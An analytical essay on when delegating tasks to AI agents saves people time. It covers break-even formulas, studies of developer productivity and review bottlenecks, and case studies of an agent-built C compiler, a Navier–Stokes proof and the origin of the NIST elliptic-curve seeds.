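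Many delegated tasks also have nothing to check the agent's work. When Astra set its limit too low, the experiment ran to the end, the software reported no error, and the charts looked normal. In a code migration, a comparable mistake would probably break the build within minutes. Without such a signal, the agent doesn't revisit its work, and the error ends up in the conclusions.

Even work that looks easy to check can go wrong this way. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with computer-checked versions. According to The Rundown AI, the company revised fourteen manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The corrections came quickly because the material was public and mathematicians could examine it, whereas a market analysis for one manager doesn't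 get that scrutiny.

Unwritten quality standards are harder to give an agent than context or a goal. Epoch's designer can tell when a chart has too much in it, but the examples show the results of that judgment without stating the rule. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article attributes 45.6% of failures in the Remote Labor Index to work below a professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. A program can easily catch the file problems by opening each file and checking it against the order, but a person who knows the professional standard has to judge the quality of the work.

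Managers can write down some standards after they see work that falls short. A manager who rejects a cluttered chart can add "no more than two lines per chart" to the instructions, which will probably improve the next one. Epoch's rubric does this on a larger scale, but people who know the job well had to write it. That effort makes sense for a recurring task such as a weekly report, but rarely for a task that comes up once.

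These causes don't explain every failure. In Epoch's search for a new training method, the agents had a clear goal and could measure their progress by running experiments, yet they achieved only a small part of the gain. They lacked an idea they needed, and more context or a stricter checker would not have supplied it.

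## Whether less supervision yields more finished work

Whether an agent saves its user time depends on how often it succeeds and how long a person spends describing the task, checking the result, and repairing or replacing failed work. If that work is quick, an agent can save time even when it fails more than half of its tasks. If it is slow, the agent can take up more time than it saves even when it completes most of them. Supervising less during the run reduces only part of the total time a person spends, and it may also lower the success rate.

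### Where a person's time goes

Before handing a library migration to an agent, a developer has to write down which version to move to, which tests were already failing and which modules the agent must leave alone. The agent then works, perhaps for an hour. Waiting wastes little time if the developer has something else to do, although returning to a half-forgotten task takes some effort. Afterwards the developer reads the changes and tries the application. If something is wrong, the developer explains the fault to the agent, repairs it by hand or starts over.

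People often need such a second round, even in ordinary chats. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. The messages don't show how often scientists corrected an answer without telling ChatGPT.

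### When delegation pays

Suppose a task takes a person d hours by hand, briefing and review take r hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the person does the task by hand after all. Delegating always costs r hours, plus another d hours in the cases that fail. Compared with doing the task by hand from the start, it saves an average of

d − (r + (1 − p)·d) = p·d − r hours.

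At OpenAI's 46% success rate for unaided tasks of two to four hours, delegating a three-hour task that needs 45 minutes of briefing and review saves an average of 0.46 × 3 − 0.75, or about 0.6 hours. Delegation breaks even when the success rate equals the briefing and review time divided by the time the task takes by hand, which is 25% here. Short tasks need a more reliable agent. If a task takes 15 minutes by hand and ten minutes to brief and review, delegation saves time only when the success rate is above 67%.

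When a task is just below the break-even point, a small rise in p makes it worth delegating. The table applies OpenAI's success rates for March and October to tasks from the middle of each length group. It assumes that briefing and review take a quarter as long as doing the task by hand.

| Task by hand | Briefing and review | Average result in March | Average result in October |
|---|---|---|---|
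| 3 hours | 45 minutes | Loses 4 minutes (23% success) | Saves 38 minutes (46% success) |
| 6 hours | 1.5 hours | Loses 43 minutes (13% success) | Saves 36 minutes (35% success) |

In March, the success rate was only two percentage points below what a three-hour task needs to break even. This calculation is the same whether the rate rose because the agents improved or because researchers learned which tasks to give them. Choosing the right tasks to delegate can matter more than the average rate. If OpenAI's rates for different kinds of work held for three-hour tasks, delegating the monitoring of a training run would save 1.6 hours, while delegating code that serves models to users would save nothing.

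Reusing a brief for similar tasks also lowers the break-even success rate. Suppose the ten minutes for the 15-minute task are half briefing and half review. If one brief serves 50 similar tasks, the briefing time falls to six seconds per task, and the break-even rate falls from 67% to 34%. Spotify's migrations benefit from this because one engineer writes a single prompt for all the affected repositories.

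The rule assumes that somebody has to do the task eventually, but a team with a long list of minor bugs can drop a failed attempt and delegate the next bug. The break-even point stays the same, but the gain is larger. In the three-hour example, each finished task takes 2.4 hours of a person's time if failures have to be redone by hand, and 1.6 hours if the person can move on to another task. Running ten agents at once doesn't change either figure, because each task still needs its own briefing and review.

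Supervision during the run adds to r, but it can also raise p. At 35% success, the six-hour task saves 36 minutes. OpenAI's agents probably finished at least 70% of such tasks when researchers could step in. At that rate, the task would save 2.7 hours, minus the time spent stepping in. A researcher could therefore spend up to two hours helping the agent and still save more time than by leaving it alone. Supervision that doesn't improve the result, such as clicking through permission prompts without reading them, only adds to r.

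### Errors that review misses

So far the calculation has assumed that review detects every failure. If it misses a share m of them, and each missed failure later costs c hours to trace, redo and clean up, the average saving becomes

p·d − r − (1 − p)·m·(c − d).

The formula subtracts d from c because the person doesn't redo a task that seems to be finished. If review misses a fifth of the failures in the three-hour example, and each takes up nine hours later, the 38-minute saving disappears. Halving the time for briefing and review would save 22 minutes per task, but letting another 12% of the failures through would cancel that saving.

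Missed errors also make people overestimate how much time they save. Someone who accepted every result and never noticed a failure would believe that delegation saved 2.25 hours per task. A colleague may later lose time to the error without knowing that an agent caused it.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

A team has to integrate and release code as well as write it, so individual time savings may not lead to more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using records of their AI tool use. It follows developers as they adopt a tool and compares them with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

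The effect shrinks as the work gets closer to the user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, commits rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) reports that the interactive tools raised the number of lines written by 741%, the code submitted for review by 65% and finished releases by 20%. Downloads also did not keep pace with the extra code, according to MIT Sloan.

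These figures give a rough idea of how much autonomous agents added over interactive ones. Moving from a 140% increase to a 180% increase means 17% more commits, and moving from a 20% increase to a 30% increase means 8% more releases, provided that Quartz's 20% is cumulative like the other figures. The gain from the tools that need the least supervision was small, but they were also the newest, and developers had had less time to learn to use them.

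Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" hypothesis, in which the slow human stages of production limit the gains from the fast ones. Suppose, for example, that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and agents make it 2.8 times as fast. The release then takes 77% of the original effort, so the same people can produce 30% more releases. If writing code took no time at all, they could produce only 56% more. The 36% was chosen to fit the result, and other explanations fit too. Some of the extra commits may be small or unimportant, and much useful software never has a formal release.

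*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied a single firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Among 802 developers, pull requests per person about doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. The firm's own measure of output, which counts merged pull requests and includes months when an engineer produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

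The order itself seems to explain little of the increase. In He and colleagues' models, most of the gain comes from a jump in developers' output when they adopted AI and a further rise as they used it more. But people who use AI more may differ in other ways, and the study treats this part of the result as an association. Some other statistical methods attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to the passage of time instead of AI.

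The reversion figure is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about smaller faults because teams revert only the problems they notice and often repair a faulty change with another change. The target also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. The average number of review comments rose by at least 40% after the order, though average review time did not change measurably.

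The extra output was expensive. While pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, so spending per developer must have risen at least 17-fold. The spending figures exclude Cursor and the time of engineers and reviewers.

### Experiments that time people

In 2025, METR published an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools than when they couldn't, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The data came from February to June of that year. People still cite the result, but it describes tools that are now outdated.

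METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

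METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers did not want to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept tedious work.

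Developers in the experiment found it particularly hard to say how long a task had taken when an agent worked unsupervised, because they often did something else while it ran. If a developer spends ten minutes writing a brief and then works on another project for 50 minutes, they could honestly record ten minutes or an hour. An accurate figure counts only the time the developer spends actively working on the task.

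METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, gave all participants the same job of speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

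Everyone got the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one speeds people up compared with working without AI. The task also had an obvious measure of success, the script's running time, which is easy to check. The speed-up could be smaller for work that a person has to read and judge. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

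Saving time also differs from producing something valuable. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about the two separately, defining value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. An agent might write documentation in ten minutes that would take a person three hours. If nobody would have written it by hand, the agent has saved no time, and the benefit depends on whether anyone reads it.

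### What an agent workday measures

Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours per eight-hour human day, a total that includes subagents and agents working in parallel.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) says this ratio counts how long agents run, whether or not they produce successful experiments or discoveries, and so rejects reading it as a threefold gain in output. The ratio is easy to misread that way, and Fortune (2026) presented it among "striking details" of how AI is helping to speed up OpenAI's research. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed command adds one workday, the same as an agent that fixes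 a serious fault in that time.

Better agents can even lower the number of agent workdays. On the OSWorld 2.0 desktop test, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in just over half the time. If OpenAI's researchers had delegated the same work and saved time in the same proportion, the 3.1 agent workdays would have fallen to about 1.7, and the agents would have finished more of the tasks.

Spending figures have a similar problem. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. This gap suggests that heavy users account for much of the average of 3.1 agents and that a typical researcher runs fewer. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day.

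OpenAI's customers pay list prices for its models, though OpenAI itself does not. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $300, agents that cost $600 a day have to save two hours a day to pay for themselves, and agents that cost $2,400 a day have to save eight. Agents can't save a researcher a full eight-hour day of work they would otherwise have done by hand, because briefing the agents and reviewing their work takes some of that time. At $2,400 a day, a customer would need the agents to also do valuable work that people would not have had time for.

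OpenAI also counts experiments, which are closer to output. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown too, so some of the increase would probably have happened without better agents. OpenAI expects research progress to be slower than these measures of activity suggest.

### Is review the limit, or have companies not adapted yet?

One explanation for the small gains in finished work is that people can only review and coordinate so much. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It expects these tasks to become the main bottlenecks, with computing power as another limit. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write online, draws on several articles that call review the new bottleneck. Such articles show that programmers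 commonly complain about review, but those whose reviews go well have less reason to write about it.

The other explanation is that companies have new tools but still work in the old way. A team may send every change to the same two senior engineers, or release software once a month however much code is ready. If so, the gains should grow as teams reorganise. He and colleagues found that output kept rising with accumulated use, which fits this view. It also fits that the firm merged about twice as many pull requests after the order without a measurable rise in average review time. But a merged pull request is an intermediate product, and the study doesn't show how much more the firm's customers received.

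Anthropic is a useful case because its staff have had early access to strong agents and good reason to reorganise their work around them. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on models, staffing and computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

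The estimate is too uncertain to be good evidence for adaptation. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. It is also easier to improve scores on well-defined tasks than to make software that customers want to use.

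For most companies, the review explanation fits the current evidence better, because Demirer and colleagues found only a modest rise in releases. Companies may still be able to move the limit by reusing briefs, improving tests so that reviewers have less to look for, or merging low-risk changes without human review, as Spotify does. The last option reduces r to almost zero for those changes, but it helps only if the automatic checks catch the failures that a reviewer would have caught.

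A company can find what limits its output by recording how long finished changes wait for review and how many reach users. If waits grow while the number of changes reaching users stays flat, adding agents will mainly make the waits longer.

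## How to tell a smoother workflow from a new capability

A company that merges twice as many code changes as last year may have better agents, or it may have the same agents with fewer interruptions, a reusable brief and a faster release process. A smoother workflow saves time on work the company already does, while a new capability can make it worth attempting work the company had ruled out.

There is no established procedure for telling the two apart. The five tests below are a proposal, and each can mislead when used alone:

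1. Splitting: did the longest task that nobody can split grow, or do more short tasks run side by side?
2. Fixed model: with the same model, does a new harness or permission setting give the same gain?
3. No help: does the agent still succeed at equally difficult tasks when nobody intervenes?
4. Older tools: could people with earlier tools have got the result at a bearable cost?
5. Specification: who supplied the description of the task and the checker?

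### What each test needs

The splitting test needs a map of which steps depend on which. One way to make one is to ask how fast the job would go with any number of capable workers. Suppose a migration takes three hours of shared design work and then two hours in each of 300 repositories. That is 603 hours of work, but 300 people could finish it in five. An agent only has to manage those five hours, even if the company adds another thousand repositories. METR likewise counts only work that people can't trivially divide. The test can mislead because better tools change what people can divide, so a group of short tasks may achieve what used to require a single long task.

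The fixed-model test requires running both the old and the new model in both the old and the new harness. Suppose the old model completes 40% of a set of tasks in the old harness and 55% in the new one, while the new model completes 50% and 75%. If an announcement gives only the 40% and the 75%, readers may credit the model with all 35 points. Changing only the model adds 10 points, changing only the harness adds 15, and the remaining 10 appear only when both change. The comparison can be unfair to a model that its maker adapted to another harness. A gain that comes entirely from the harness can still be new to users if the model did not do that work in any earlier harness.

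The no-help test needs tasks chosen in advance, a rule for what counts as an intervention, and somebody who checks the results. Choosing the tasks in advance stops people from handing over easier work as they learn what agents do well. METR's fixed-task pilot has the same advantage. The no-help test also needs enough tasks. If one agent completes 10 of 20 tasks and another completes 14, the difference may be due to chance, because two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. People can also help before the run instead of during it. An engineer who spends a day on the brief and the tests, then leaves the agent alone, has made no interventions but may have helped more than one who answered five questions during the run.

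Applying the older-tools test requires knowing what the work used to cost and whether anybody tried it. Suppose a small repair is worth $500 to a company, but a contractor would charge $2,000, so the company doesn't order it. If an agent can do it for $100, including review, the company gets something it never had before, but only the price is new, because contractors could always have done the repair. The test is misleading when the old cost is only an estimate, or when a problem stayed open because few people worked on it.

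The specification test identifies who chose the problem, wrote the requirements, built the check and recognised a correct result. This shows which ability is new without diminishing the achievement, just as a mathematician who proves somebody else's conjecture gets full credit for the proof. Contributions such as published standards and earlier research that the model learned from are easy to overlook.

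### Six cases

| Case | Longer unsplittable task? | Same gain with the model fixed? | Success without help? | Possible earlier at a bearable cost? | Specification and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled inbox triage | No | Yes, the schedule provides it | Depends on the model, not the schedule | Partly, with filters or an assistant | The user; no automatic checker |
| Auto-approve | No | Yes | Fewer clicks are no evidence | Yes, by clicking | Unchanged |
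| Library migration | Mostly no | Partly | Often, but many major upgrades fail | Regular code yes, irregular code only slowly | Engineers, documentation, existing tests |
| C compiler | Yes, in short sessions | Apparently not | Agents wrote the code; a person kept improving the tests | Yes, but at a much higher price | A researcher, public test suites, an existing compiler |
| Navier–Stokes | Probably, but of unknown length | Unknown | No, staff redirected the agents | No | A prize committee's problem; a proof checker |
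| Elliptic-curve seeds | No evidence of it | Unknown | Apparently, in one case | Yes, with the right guess | An employee; the published seeds |

Suppose an agent runs every hour, or 8,760 times a year, to sort new email and draft replies. Each message is a small job that rarely depends on more than a few others. If the user started the same agent by hand each morning, it would sort the messages just as well, only later. Older mail filters could sort by sender or keyword, and a paid human assistant could do the rest. Software that could interpret the content of a message was a new capability when it first appeared, but putting it on a schedule makes the workflow smoother.

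The inbox has no test suite, so a message wrongly filed as unimportant may go unnoticed until somebody complains. The user can read a random sample of the archive, but even if 100 sampled messages contain no mistakes, the error rate across the archive could still be about 3%.

Auto-approve is the simplest case of a smoother workflow, because the model stays the same. Suppose a job takes 40 minutes of agent work and has ten permission prompts, each of which the user takes an average of six minutes to notice. The job takes 100 minutes with prompts and 40 without them. Still, the setting may depend on an earlier advance, because better models can make a workflow safe enough to use. It would be reckless to switch off approvals for an agent that often deletes the wrong files.

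The evidence from library migration is mixed. Spotify's migration consists mostly of separate jobs, older scripts already handled the regular code, and the choice of harness affects how many upgrades succeed. Agents do add something when the code is irregular. Engineers could always rewrite that code by hand, but this could take so long that companies put it off, as Asana did with its tests.

It is harder to say how much agents have improved at migrations since 2025, because later tests used different upgrades. Somebody could repeat Almeida and colleagues' 2025 experiment on the same ten applications with a current agent, but the result would need some caution because migrated versions of those applications may be in the agent's training data.

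### The compiler built by parallel agents

The agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and can build Linux and other large programs, such as databases and video software.

The compiler can't fully replace GCC, the free compiler that programmers commonly use. Some projects don't build with it. Its own tools for the last stages of producing a runnable program are still faulty, so the demonstration used GCC's. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. For one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, its code came to more than 60 kilobytes, above Linux's limit of 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed.

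Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the nearly 2,000 sessions would have averaged less than three hours each. Every session started with a fresh context window, and the agent had to learn the state of the project from the code and the progress notes, so no single agent sustained the work for two weeks. But later sessions built on earlier ones, which made the work much more connected than 2,000 separate coding problems.

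At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault lay in that selection, and further rounds narrowed it down. This let the agents work on faults in different files at the same time. The model had not changed, so this part of the gain came from the harness.

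The model mattered too. Carlini had used the project to test the whole Claude 4 series. Models before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could build Linux. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the harness may have changed between attempts, but it is good evidence that improvements in the model were necessary.

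Agents wrote the code without active human help, while Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the agents' working environment. That work included finding good test suites, watching for mistakes and adding tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks that stopped such changes. Carlini also added a fast mode that ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running them all instead of making progress.

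People have written C compilers since the 1970s, so this result was possible long before, but not for $20,000. That amount pays for about 133 hours of work at the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its 2025 experiment. A programmer would have to write about 750 lines an hour to produce as much code in that time. The $20,000 does not include Carlini's own time, but even adding several weeks of it would not change the conclusion.

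A customer could have done much the same, because Opus 4.6 was for sale and the loop that restarted the agents was only a few lines long. The customer would also have needed skill in designing tests and a project that was as easy to check. Few new products come with large test suites and a free, working program to compare against. Willison (2026), summarising Chris Lattner's review of the compiler, writes that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. Lattner also argues that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a task for AI. A library migration is this kind of work, and the old version can serve as the program to compare against.

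### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the answer its agents found: it can, if a suitable smooth outside force acts on it. This settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The work went as follows:

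1. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and on a few others. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it may not.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction.
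3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. They also replaced the model with a further trained version partway through.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

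Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would add up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of runtime. They produced about 130 billion tokens of output, more than 900 times as many as the compiler took. The total runtime is a poor measure of the task's length, because many agents were exploring different approaches. But the steps of a proof depend on one another, and Lean would have rejected a collection of short results that didn't fit together. The agents must therefore have completed a long piece of connected reasoning, though nobody can say how long it would take a person, since no person had finished the task.

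OpenAI hasn't shown what GPT-6 Astra would have achieved with the same number of agents, so it's unclear how much the model contributed and how much the system around it did. The Euler result suggests that the number of agents was not the whole explanation, because about 100 were enough for a major open problem.

The proof fails the no-help test, at least as an example of work without direction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. People decided where to assign the agents and which results to share, while the agents worked out the mathematics. There is also no success rate to report, because OpenAI tried several famous problems, announced the ones its agents solved, and moved agents off the others before anyone could tell how those attempts would have ended.

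According to Scientific American, two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had already realised that the outside force, which most experts leave out of the problem, might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used that approach, with the help of Anthropic's models, to prove on August 15 that the Euler equations break down under an outside force. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about their work.

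OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. The dispute affects how much of the result one should attribute to the agents, but not whether the proof is correct. The earlier work also complicates the older-tools test, because experts using existing models were already getting close to a result that people had failed to reach without AI for 90 years.

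The Clay Institute had stated the problem exactly, and Lean checks proofs very strictly. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but that is far easier than checking the whole proof.

Customers could not have done this in September. The model was not on sale, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", at least a hundred times the compiler's cost. Customers could have used GPT-6 Astra for the last step, translating a finished proof into Lean.

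### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Websites and software use elliptic curves to prove that a message comes from the right sender. The curves in a US standard from 2000 depend on numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without saying where they came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells the most popular theory, that an NSA employee made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence about two colleagues.

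Faridi (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an employee put the question to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning that theory. Claude found the answer in under half an hour. Owen (2026) describes the steps in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Claude guessed that the seeds came from one of the random-number generators available to programmers in the 1990s, and wrote a program to look for traces of these generators. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This had a one in 5,810 probability of arising by chance, but one common generator leaves exactly this pattern.

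Other seeds contained less of the generator's output, so Claude used a standard mathematical method to reconstruct the rest. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. These times fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

The answer is easy to check, because anyone can start the generator at the right second and get the published seeds. The engineer who had offered a reward for the solution confirmed it this way with a new program. Valsorda (2026) notes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that about half of the seeds that would have worked never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why. Even so, someone free to choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable seeds would have had only about a billion options, too few to aim for the kind of rare weak curve that critics had worried about.

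People could have found the origin years ago with ordinary tools, but they lacked the right guess. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. The latest of the main seeds was the 7,026th candidate after its starting time, and each candidate uses 20 numbers from the generator. Trying every second as a starting time would therefore take about nine trillion numbers, which an ordinary computer could probably generate within a day. Owen reports that some Anthropic employees had also searched for the joke sentence and found nothing.

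The mystery of the seeds lasted more than 25 years, but few people worked on it, and many of those were looking for a sentence. Far more effort had gone into Navier–Stokes without success, so it is much stronger evidence of an ability that people did not already have. The seeds are also no evidence that agents can do longer tasks, but they do show that a model can come up with a promising explanation, connect it to known methods and test it without waiting for a person.

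The employee may have helped by leaving out the joke theory. To find out, Anthropic could ask the same question repeatedly, with and without the theory in the prompt. A customer can rerun the published code, but nobody has shown whether a model on sale in October would have made the same guess. Testing this now requires a model without internet access whose training data ends before the answer became public.

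### Gradual progress or a change in kind

These cases fit two general views of AI progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to have large effects, but over decades. They treat inventing a method, building a useful product and getting organisations to rely on it as separate processes, and say the last one is slow. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings and jobs around them.

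Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. Durable execution and version control are older than language models. Developers who adopted autonomous agents added far more commits than releases, and none of the work in Epoch's October test was good enough to accept. The most striking successes came in mathematics and on a cryptographic puzzle, where people could use the answer without reorganising a company. Mathematicians can accept a computer-checked proof within days, but a hospital that wants agents to handle patient records has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

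The opposing argument is that steady gains in task length lead to a change in kind once an agent can finish a whole piece of connected work. A thousand agents that each lose track after an hour can't complete a 40-hour task that nobody knows how to split, however cheap they are. The table uses the formulas from Ord's two models to show an agent's chance of completing such a task as its 50% horizon grows:

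| 50% horizon | Constant error rate | Falling error rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 0.002% | 3% |
| 5 hours | 0.4% | 9% |
| 10 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |

If the error rate is constant during a task, three doublings of the horizon take the agent from almost certain failure to an even chance of success. At one doubling every 3.6 to 7 months, that would take 11 to 21 months. The change would seem new to users, even though the horizon had grown at a steady rate. The compiler project looks similar, since successive models went from producing barely working compilers to producing one that could build Linux.

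The change can come earlier when there is a good checker. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success and the checker reliably recognises success, it takes about 16 attempts on average to finish a task. This may be one reason mathematics has advanced so quickly. However, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and an agent may fail some tasks every time.

The two sides make different factual predictions about how sharp such a change will be. If the error rate falls during long tasks, as Hamilton's fits suggest, the agent in the last column improves much more gradually, and even an early version would sometimes succeed. The two sides may also disagree about how far the gains extend. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different absolute levels, and no sign that growth is slowing. That supports the argument for a threshold, but nobody has measured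 a comparable trend for work that only human judgment can assess.

Another part of the dispute is about the word "new". In the compiler example, both sides can agree that Opus 4.6 produced a compiler that could build Linux when Opus 4.5 could not, that a person designed the checks, and that programmers had been writing compilers for decades. Some people call the result new because no agent had done it before, while others call it ordinary progress because compilers already existed and the improvement came in steps. Both may still make the same predictions about the next project.

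Claims about the size of an advance have the same problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale has units that always stand for the same amount of ability. Measured in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks like an explosion, because it added 6.7 hours to the horizon, more than all earlier models together had achieved. The same data look like steady progress when measured in doublings, with 1.2 for this step and about 6.5 between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

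Lewis adds that the value of an improvement depends on the kind of work. An autopilot has to get nearly everything right to be usable, while a system that occasionally makes a scientific breakthrough is valuable even if it usually fails. An agent can therefore transform mathematics but be of little use for a company's accounts.

The disagreement over adoption is easier to settle. If slow organisations are the main obstacle, companies that redesign their work around today's agents should release much more software. If the main obstacle is the agents' failures, reorganising will help less, and releases should rise mainly when agents complete more tasks unaided. A company could test this by giving some teams a new review process and others a better model, then comparing how much software each group releases to customers.
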